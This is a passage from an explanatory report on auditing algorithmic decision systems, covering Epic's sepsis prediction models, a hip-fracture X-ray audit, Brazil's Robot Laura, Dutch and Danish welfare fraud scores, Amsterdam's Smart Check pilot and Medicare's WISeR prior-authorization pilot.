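Other hospitals then got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of the spread seems to come from differences between the hospitals' patients. According to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

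A study of five hospitals found that Epic's model was more accurate than simple bedside scores at higher thresholds, but TechTarget reports that its alerts came later. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. In its 2021 statement on the Michigan study, Epic had called that hospital's threshold relatively low. Both replies can be correct, because lowering the threshold produces earlier alerts but also more false ones, and only a better model can remove that trade-off.

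TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, and none of the five tools averaged more than 0.79. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, acknowledges that new versions of several tools are expected to let hospitals adapt them to their own data.

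Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022. It told Becker's that development had begun in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version trains on each hospital's own data and predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, so it no longer depends on billing codes.

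*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Wong and Singh had both worked on the 2021 study. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

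| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of tested patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Detection rate if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

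The new version performed better than the old one at every site and threshold. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. This time the company's own AUCs, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

Staff would still have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. Wong and colleagues also checked the scores by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which the model did unexpectedly badly.

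The AUC does not reflect the sepsis cases left out of the test. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis by the end of that hour and had no blood count. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but those patients still had sepsis and no usable score. At Michigan they made up almost a third of all sepsis cases, so a model expected to catch 60% of a ward's cases would catch only about 42%.

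### How a model goes wrong on the ward

Epic's first version used antibiotics as one of its predictors. Patients who get antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, because a doctor has already suspected an infection. A model that uses treatment as an input can therefore score well by repeating the doctor's judgement, and it will be weakest for the patients the doctor has overlooked. Auditors can check for this by discarding every score from after treatment began, as the Michigan team did. When Wong and colleagues compared the second version with the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

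Image models can make the same mistake. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for detecting pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 among patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and only 0.77 among patients without one. The model had partly learned to recognise drains, so it performed worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

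This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies an illness in the training data but isn't part of the illness. The hospital where a scan was taken can also become a shortcut. When Liu and colleagues plotted brain scans from four sites without first standardising them, the largest differences were between the sites. If one site had supplied most of the patients with a disease, a model could have learned to recognise that site's scans instead of the disease. The plot shows a risk in the data rather than an actual failure, but Liu and colleagues also cite a COVID-19 model that testers could mislead with the position of a patient's shoulders or the markers that show left and right on an X-ray.

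Testing at a new hospital can reveal a shortcut that depends on the old hospital's scanner. It is much less likely to reveal a shortcut that depends on chest drains, because other hospitals use drains too. To find that shortcut, an auditor has to check the results for patients with drains separately from those without.

A model's performance can also decline after a successful test, which is known as drift. The patients may change, for example when a hospital opens a cancer unit, or a new scanner may alter the images. A hospital may also tell its coders to record sepsis more readily. A model trained on the old codes will then seem to underestimate risk, although the patients are no sicker than before. Alerts can cause drift as well. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if staff order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both.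 The alerts would then help to create the cases that make the model look accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### The medical algorithmic audit

These problems do not show up in a single accuracy figure, so Liu and colleagues proposed a procedure for finding them. They adapted a framework that Raji and others had written for companies auditing their own AI. The procedure divides the work between developers, who can change a model, and hospitals, which can usually change only how they use it.

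An audit starts with scoping, in which the auditor writes down what the system is for, who will use it and on which patients, and how it should improve care. The auditor also lists any outcomes so serious that they must never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

The next step is mapping, which covers both the software and the care around it. Liu and colleagues borrow failure mode and effects analysis from engineering. The auditor sets out each stage of the process, from taking the image to treating the patient, and asks how that stage could fail and what would follow. Each risk gets scores for its severity, its likely frequency and, where useful, how easily staff would notice it. These scores are combined into a risk priority number, which determines what to investigate first.

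The number is only useful for ranking. In an audit of a hip-fracture model, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). If an auditor multiplies the two, a possibly fatal error that happens twice a year scores 4, the same as a harmless error that happens every few hours, though few hospitals would consider them equally urgent. Liu and colleagues warn against treating any particular number as safe and acknowledge that such analyses can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

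The auditor then collects the evidence, including descriptions of the data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model. Liu and colleagues give the full training data a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still fail on new ones. They also think an auditor can get most of the benefit of seeing the system's code by sending it new cases. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about this, but a hospital has an advantage over most outside testers because it can submit cases from real patients whose diagnoses it knows.

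Testing has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, someone examines the individual mistakes for anything they have in common. Subgroup testing compares error rates by age or sex, and by features that matter for the particular task, such as the type of scanner or the presence of a drain. Adversarial testing deliberately changes the input to see what makes the model fail. Small subgroups produce many chance findings, so a suspicious result needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

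Finally, the auditor decides what to do about the risks. A developer can retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital can require a human check, stop using the model for certain patients or withdraw it. It can also agree in advance to switch the system off if performance falls below a set level. The audit ends with a written report and a plan for the next audit. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report near misses too, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that prevented the harm.

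### The hip-fracture model

Oakden-Rayner, who helped write the procedure, tried it on a model that detects fractures at the top of the thigh bone in X-rays. The model was meant to help get patients admitted to an orthopaedic team, with further scans if necessary. The hoped-for benefits included faster surgery and less unnecessary imaging. The model had performed better than radiologists overall, and its error rate was 2.5%.

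The auditor examined the errors one by one and found that many involved abnormal bones or joints, for example in patients with Paget's disease, which deforms bone. Nobody had labelled these patients as a group, so the auditor had every hip with such an abnormality labelled and calculated the error rate for this group, which was 50%.

An overall error rate can easily hide this. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 X-rays show abnormal bones and the model gets 25 wrong, including 5 of those 10. Its error rate is 2.5% overall and 2.0% on the other 990 X-rays, so the abnormal cases raise the average by only half a percentage point. A comparison by age and sex might not have found the problem either.

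For patients with deformed bones, the main concern was false alarms. The audit recommended further monitoring and suggested excluding these patients from the intended use if more data confirmed the problem. Excluding them would work only if staff could identify them before the model processed the X-ray. Liu and colleagues also worried that excluding groups could give some patients worse care than others.

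The model also missed an obvious displaced fracture, in which the broken parts of the bone have moved out of line. Most human errors in reading scans are failures of perception, such as overlooking something subtle or stopping the search after finding one abnormality. A radiologist might therefore assume that the software can handle the obvious cases and save her attention for the difficult ones. With this model, she could then miss obvious fractures that she would almost always have caught herself.

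### Robot Laura in Brazil

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had analysed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas, which had audited the child-welfare model, audited Laura that year. This time the report came out in full, as IDB's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021).

Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the audit of Laura a second-party audit in their text and a third-party audit in a table. "Second-party" is the better label because the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which they say commissioned the audit, had a stake in the system. In July 2020 the bank approved a $128,000 grant for an emergency-department project using Laura, according to its project page, *Laura Digital Emergency Department (Laura Digital ED) with Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The bank also agreed the scope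 of the audit, which limited the analysis of bias to sex and age.

The Laura model predicts death in hospital from a patient's age, sex, location, length of stay and last five sets of vital signs. Its developers trained it on about 121,000 hospital stays and discarded the final 12 hours of data before each outcome, which makes it harder for the model to score well by detecting patients who are already dying. For the audit, the developers supplied 2,874 records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. The auditors dropped seven patients under 18 because there were too few to analyse.

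Laura flagged 31.2% of the men and 26.2% of the women, but only 17.4% of the men and 12.3% of the women died. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this over-prediction as deliberate. The original audit suggested only that it might come from an effort to avoid missing patients. If so, the effort worked, because Laura missed only 23 of the 421 deaths. About half of the patients it flagged died.

Much of the over-prediction follows from the threshold. The hospital flagged anyone with a score above 0.069, a predicted risk of roughly 7%, so it should have expected far more alerts than deaths. But the auditors also found that the scores were too high. Patients who scored 0.05, for example, had a risk of death below 5%. The auditors recommended recalibrating the model around the threshold.

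Galdon Clavell and Magaard most emphasise the result for patients aged 18 to 39. Precision was 67.9% for men and 39.3% for women in this age group. The disparity ratios were 1.35 and 0.78 relative to men aged 60 and over, the audit's comparison group, and both fall outside the target band. The counts below come from the audit, and the detection and false-positive rates are calculated from them.

| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Men | Women |
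|---|---|---|
| All patients | 143 | 217 |
| Died | 20 | 12 |
| Flagged | 28 | 28 |
| Flagged and died | 19 | 11 |
| Precision | 67.9% | 39.3% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 92% |
| False-positive rate | 7.3% | 8.3% |

The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates the risk for young women and recommended warning hospital staff. The precision figures don't support this. Lower precision for young women means that a larger share of those flagged survived, so if anything the system overestimated their risk. Most of the gap in precision between young men and women comes from the base rates, as in the COMPAS dispute. 14% of the young men died, compared with 5.5% of the young women. If the women had died at the men's rate, and the detection and false-positive rates had stayed the same, precision for the women would have been about 64%.

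Missed deaths would be better evidence of underestimated risk, but there were hardly any. Laura missed one of the 12 young women who died and one of the 20 young men. The disparity ratio of 1.43 for young women, which the auditors treated as a warning sign, therefore depends on a single patient. In the group aged 40 to 59, Laura missed four of the 52 women who died and two of the 60 men. The pattern may be real and is worth checking in the other hospitals' records, but there are too few missed deaths to justify telling staff that the system is less safe for women.

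Some of the other findings are more certain. The developers replaced patients' names with bed numbers, which the auditors considered too easy to trace back to a person. The company also did not fully inform hospital staff of the model's limits, including how accurate it was for different groups.

### Silent trials

The Laura records have another limitation, which affects any test of a system already in use. If a nurse responds to an alert in time to save the patient, the alert counts as false, so the system appears less precise when staff respond well.

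A silent trial avoids this by running the system on live cases without showing its output to the staff who make decisions about care. The hospital connects the model to its current records, stores every score and treats patients as usual. Afterwards it compares the scores with what happened to the patients. It can then choose a threshold for alerts, count how many each shift would have received and see how many would have come before a doctor acted.

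Testing on live data can also expose faults that are hard to see in historical records. For example, a blood result may carry the time a nurse drew the sample, even though the laboratory reported it an hour later. A test on old records might therefore give the model the result an hour before it was available, but in a silent trial the model receives it only after the laboratory reports it.

Silent trials cannot show whether staff would act on the alerts, ignore them or trust them too much, or whether patients would do better. They also raise an ethical problem if a score suggests that a patient is in immediate danger and nobody on the ward can see the score. A hospital should decide before the trial whether anyone will monitor the scores and when that person may intervene.

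The best time for a silent trial is before launch, because it is hard to turn off a system's alerts once staff rely on them. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so the new version sent alerts while the old one ran silently. This may have favoured the new version slightly, since only its alerts could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a case of sepsis.

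### Should local validation replace external validation?

Wong and colleagues cite *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*, a 2023 paper by Van Calster and others. If a model's performance depends on the patients, the records and the year, a successful test at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at another. On this view, each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and retest it regularly, instead of relying on a single external validation.

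The sepsis results support much of this. A threshold score of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, even with a model adapted to its own data. Neither hospital could have chosen its threshold from a published average. A single test also cannot detect drift that begins later.

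Local tests are less reliable at small hospitals, which have fewer cases to test on. If a hospital sees 50 sepsis cases in a year and the model detects 30 of them, the measured detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The hospital could hardly tell a good model from a mediocre one, and it would take years to notice a gradual decline. Many hospitals also lack the staff to run these tests. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to support data scientists who can do this work. It also warned that hospitals might find it impossible to validate more complex models locally, which would leave more of the responsibility with developers.

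A hospital can also repeat the developer's mistake in its own test. If it had tested Epic's first model against its own billing codes and included scores from after treatment began, it might have confirmed the company's figures. The Michigan study was valuable because independent researchers questioned the definition of a case and published the result, which could warn other hospitals in a way that a private local test could not.

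Some models work well outside the health system that developed them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 emergency department encounters at another health system, Summa Health, and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside the hospital, so emergency departments may be an easier setting.

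Hospitals should therefore use local validation in addition to external validation, not in place of it. Independent tests that use the same definition of the outcome at several hospitals can show whether a model is worth buying and where it tends to fail. Each hospital can then run a silent trial to set its local threshold, and can check regularly for drift. Small hospitals could pool their results to get enough cases.

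Health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study of American hospitals by Nong and others. Epic says that it advises customers to validate and customise its models. All four systems in the 2026 study had adapted the new version to their own patients before launch, so the study cannot show how the model performs at a hospital that does not adapt it. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

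## 2018 to 2026: Systems that decide benefits are opened to scrutiny

Hospitals could check Epic's sepsis model because they held their own patients' records. Outsiders who want to check a welfare office's fraud score don't have the records they need, and the office often refuses to share them. Between 2018 and 2026, courts, journalists and rights groups got evidence mostly through lawsuits and public-records requests, though the amount they obtained limited what they could prove.

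### Two Dutch systems and a court ruling

In 2019, the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

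A second system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), combined personal data from several government bodies between 2014 and 2020 to look for possible fraud. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) point out in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the authorities used it only in specific neighbourhoods, often ones where many residents had a migration background. In February 2020, after civil society groups sued, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Because the state had not disclosed the risk model, the court could not check how it worked, and counted this secrecy against the state. The court reached its ruling without establishing how often SyRI was wrong.

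A court can also order experts to examine a system, as happened in Buenos Aires with a facial recognition system that the law restricted to finding fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the experts found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and that the system was then declared unconstitutional.

### Rotterdam's score and the constructed profiles

Rotterdam began using a fraud score for welfare recipients in 2018. The consulting firm Accenture built the scoring model and trained it on known fraud cases and 315 variables about each person. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through a records request. The city also told the newsroom that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to the newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare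 fraud algorithm*.

Someone with a working copy of a model can test it with the profile of an imaginary claimant. The tester records the score, changes one detail, such as the claimant's command of Dutch, and runs the model again. Any difference in the score must come from that detail. The tester can then change several details at once to see whether their effects add up. The reporters had the model itself, so they could repeat these tests as often as they liked without the city's help.

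The imaginary people that testers create may be implausible. If a tester adds three children to a profile but leaves the household size at one, the model receives a combination that would never occur in practice. The Rotterdam reporters also had anonymised data on real residents, which helped them build realistic cases. One of the profiles with the highest risk was a non-Dutch mother struggling financially, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the algorithm also ranked people on their clothing.

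These tests show how the model scores a given person, but they don't measure how often it was wrong about real migrant mothers. Whatever the model's error rate, a welfare office would struggle to justify raising someone's fraud risk score because they speak Dutch poorly.

Van Schie and colleagues argue that people could have foreseen this without access to the model. In 2021 a Rotterdam alderman had published the list of variables, which included language courses, neighbourhood, partner history and several indicators related to motherhood. Reading such a list takes little effort, and an office can do it before launch. But it is a weak test on its own, because a reader cannot tell from a variable's name whether the model uses it to raise or lower the score. A model with no suspicious variable names can also produce unequal results, as Amsterdam later discovered.

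The reporting's effect in Rotterdam is unclear. Van Schie and colleagues write that the city discontinued the score after the article came out in March 2023, but their own table lists the score as in use from 2018 to 2021. If the table is right, the reporters tested a score that the city had already stopped using.

### What Amnesty could and could not prove in Denmark

Amnesty International got much less from Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), the agency that pays Danish welfare benefits. Its researchers worked on the case from May 2022 to April 2024 and describe their methods in *How We Did It*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). UDK gave them redacted documents on the design of some of its fraud algorithms, but refused to hand over the full code and data and turned down a joint audit. It said that the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit knowledge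 of the models.

Denmark pays supplements to some single people, and an algorithm called Really Single is meant to predict whether a claimant lives alone. The documents still included SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. Inputs about housing, including one for "atypical" residents, appeared to contribute a lot. Amnesty argued that this puts people at risk if they live in unusual households, such as migrant families with several generations living together. Another algorithm, Model Abroad, scores claimants on their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

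The evidence is stronger for Model Abroad than for Really Single. If a fraud model scores people on their foreign ties, its design documents are enough to show that it treats them differently. The documents could not show whether Really Single flags migrant families more often, or is wrong about them more often, because that requires data on the model's results.

Amnesty therefore asked for the outcomes by demographic group. UDK replied that it did not hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrites the records of high-risk cases. This is worse than a refusal, because UDK itself could not test those cases for bias retrospectively.

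The researchers filled part of the gap through two focus groups and 34 interviews with officials, politicians, academics, journalists and affected people. One interviewee compared being under investigation to "sitting at the end of the gun". Interviews can document this kind of harm, which error rates don't measure, but they can't show how common it is, particularly since Amnesty recruited claimants through support organisations and many people were too afraid of reprisals to take part. The Danish authorities dispute some of the findings.

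Amnesty could not do even this much technical work in the Indian state of Telangana. The state's Samagra Vedika system performs entity resolution, which means deciding which records in different databases belong to the same person. If it merges a poor widow's record with that of a car owner who has the same name, she may look too rich for a food subsidy. To measure how often this happens, an auditor needs a sample of the matches and a way of checking them. Amnesty was refused access, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, and in 2024 it published its human rights findings and a method for auditing the system, but could not measure how often the system was wrong.

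### Amsterdam tries to build a fair score

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the best test so far of whether good practice is enough, because the city did nearly everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend and then let outsiders examine the result. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately. The reporters had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations.

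When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may send the application to an investigator. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a system to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year.

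The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions staff can trace back to individual inputs. It used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, along with stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The system flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in its Algorithm Register, sets out a procedure in which one employee would check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

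The training data were a weaker point. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels showing which cases had deserved investigation were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn the same bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in normal work. A model trained on such a mix tends to flag too many people unless its developers correct for the difference.

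The city carried out a human rights impact assessment and got approval from its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's criticism, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. The members still opposed the project, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They considered it disproportionate to score every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system.

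### Which errors the city tried to equalise

The city had to choose one measure of fairness because it could not satisfy every measure at once, as in the COMPAS dispute. The figures below, from Lighthouse Reports, describe the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
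| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam chose the measure in the third row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Dividing by the whole group was a questionable choice because it hides the risk to each person who could be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 47% of the Dutch ones, were labelled "investigation worthy", so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. If the city had reached its target and brought the non-Dutch figure in the third row down to 13.7%, with the same labels,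 blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for blameless Dutch applicants.

The first serious test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

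To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 past cases with a non-Western nationality deserved investigation, compared with 40 of 100 with a Western one. If each of the 60 counts as five sixths of a case and each of the 40 that did not deserve investigation counts as one and a quarter, the non-Western group contributes 50 cases of each kind. Swapping the two weights for the Western group gives the same balance. Using a stand-in for nationality, such as the number of addresses, then improves the model's predictions less.

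On the old applications, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports later found that reweighting had put full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, at a greater disadvantage.

### The live pilot

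In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows which groups the caseworkers and each version of the model wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
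| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had switched direction. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

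The model flagged too many applications because its threshold suited data in which half the cases were suspicious, and raising it would have helped. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversal. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones in ways that the model's weights did not fit. Staff also judged whether each flag was correct, so if they became more or less strict with some groups, the model's errors would appear to change. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no human decisions from the same months to compare it with, but the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications.

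Chance may also explain some of the reversal. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both groups equally. The city would have needed more applications to be sure, and de Koning's team asked for about another 12 months of testing.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The public register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists equal treatment and better detection among the system's advantages. The entry does not include any of the pilot's results.

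### Can such a system be made fair?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the failure was inevitable. He warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. Developers can always divide people into smaller groups, but eventually there are too few cases in each group to test. The case of the parents supports his argument, because correcting for one group made things worse for another without the city noticing. De Zwart also objects to judging people by the past behaviour of others, an objection that better statistics would not answer.

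Smart Check was one model in one short pilot, with a threshold that was clearly wrong, so it is weak evidence for his claim about every possible system. The process also worked in one important respect, because the city measured the bias and stopped within months, whereas the childcare scandal lasted for years. Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased, against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

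The pilot shows that passing a bias test on old cases doesn't guarantee that a system will be fair in new ones, even when competent people run the test in good faith. It doesn't rule out a fraud score that treats groups acceptably. The Participation Council's objection is harder to dismiss, because it would hold even if the model had worked. If about 97% of applicants are honest, a city needs a strong reason to score them all, and neither €2.4 million nor a modest gain in accuracy is obviously enough. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited systems for government ministries, would allow such profiling only under strictly defined conditions.

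De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Its errors would be much less harmful, since a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. It would still miss people, and it could miss some groups more than others.

### Medicare pays companies to review requests for treatment

The largest new case in 2026 involves Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before a treatment. In January 2026 the government began a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington that requires approval for more than a dozen kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is due to run until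 the end of 2031. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, encourages them to use AI.

The AI companies receive a share of Medicare's savings. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". By that wording, a company might also profit when a doctor gives up on a request. Medicare reimburses its usual regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they don't have this financial reason to refuse requests.

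The government defends the pilot by citing an estimate that up to $5.8 billion of Medicare spending in 2022 went to services with minimal benefit (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*), and some of the services have a history of fraud. CMS states that Medicare's coverage rules have not changed, that emergency care is exempt, and that "all recommendations for non-payment are determined by appropriately licensed clinicians" (quoted in The Dispute Index, 2026, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*). A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. According to the National Law Review, CMS will audit the companies' decisions.

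How much the clinician protects patients depends on how the review works. Knowles describes a process in which the AI assesses the request first and a clinician at the company then reviews any denial. A clinician who starts from the AI's denial and has little time may uphold it out of automation bias, and her employer gains if she does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has asked whether reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software.

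EFF sued CMS for records in March and in September published about 1,000 pages, including contracts and complaints. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents them as proof of widespread delays and denials of care. EFF (2026) released over 800 more pages in October. Hanson describes letters in this second batch in which CMS complained to four of the six companies within three months of the launch. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company, Genzeon, had agreed to decide within three. The Arizona company, Zyter, had sent no decision letters at all. Ohio's online portal was due to open on January 5 and was still not working on February 5, when an extension ran out.

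Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said did not affect clinical review. Most of the letters deal with deadlines and paperwork, so they show how badly the companies managed the work but reveal little about whether their decisions were right. The exception is a letter to Virtix Health in Washington, in which CMS questioned the company's pattern of denials.

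The first independent measurement of the pilot's effect came in November. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied than trends elsewhere would predict. The gap was widest in the first three months. Some of that early drop may reflect requests stuck in the backlogs CMS was complaining about at the time.

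The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, which is the main dispute over WISeR. They also measured the effect of the whole programme, and any form of prior approval creates paperwork that discourages doctors, so the drop might have been much the same if humans had done all the reviews. Individual cases suggest that some of the harm is real. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because nobody had told him before his first trip that he needed approval. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two.

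CMS could measure how accurate the reviews are by having independent doctors judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without seeing the company's decision. It could then publish each company's error rates and the share of refusals in which a clinician had overruled the software. Congress has so far argued mainly about whether to end the pilot. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that left WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

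### Do auditors need the model or the outcomes?

These cases bear on a dispute about what access auditors should demand. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires seeing inside a system, not only sending it queries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the black box "largely a myth". In their experience, an auditor mostly needs to know what happened to the people a system scored, and can often find out without the developer's cooperation. They cite LibTech India, a group that documented delays and rejections by caste in a rural jobs scheme by analysing records of tens of millions of wage payments, without needing access to a model.

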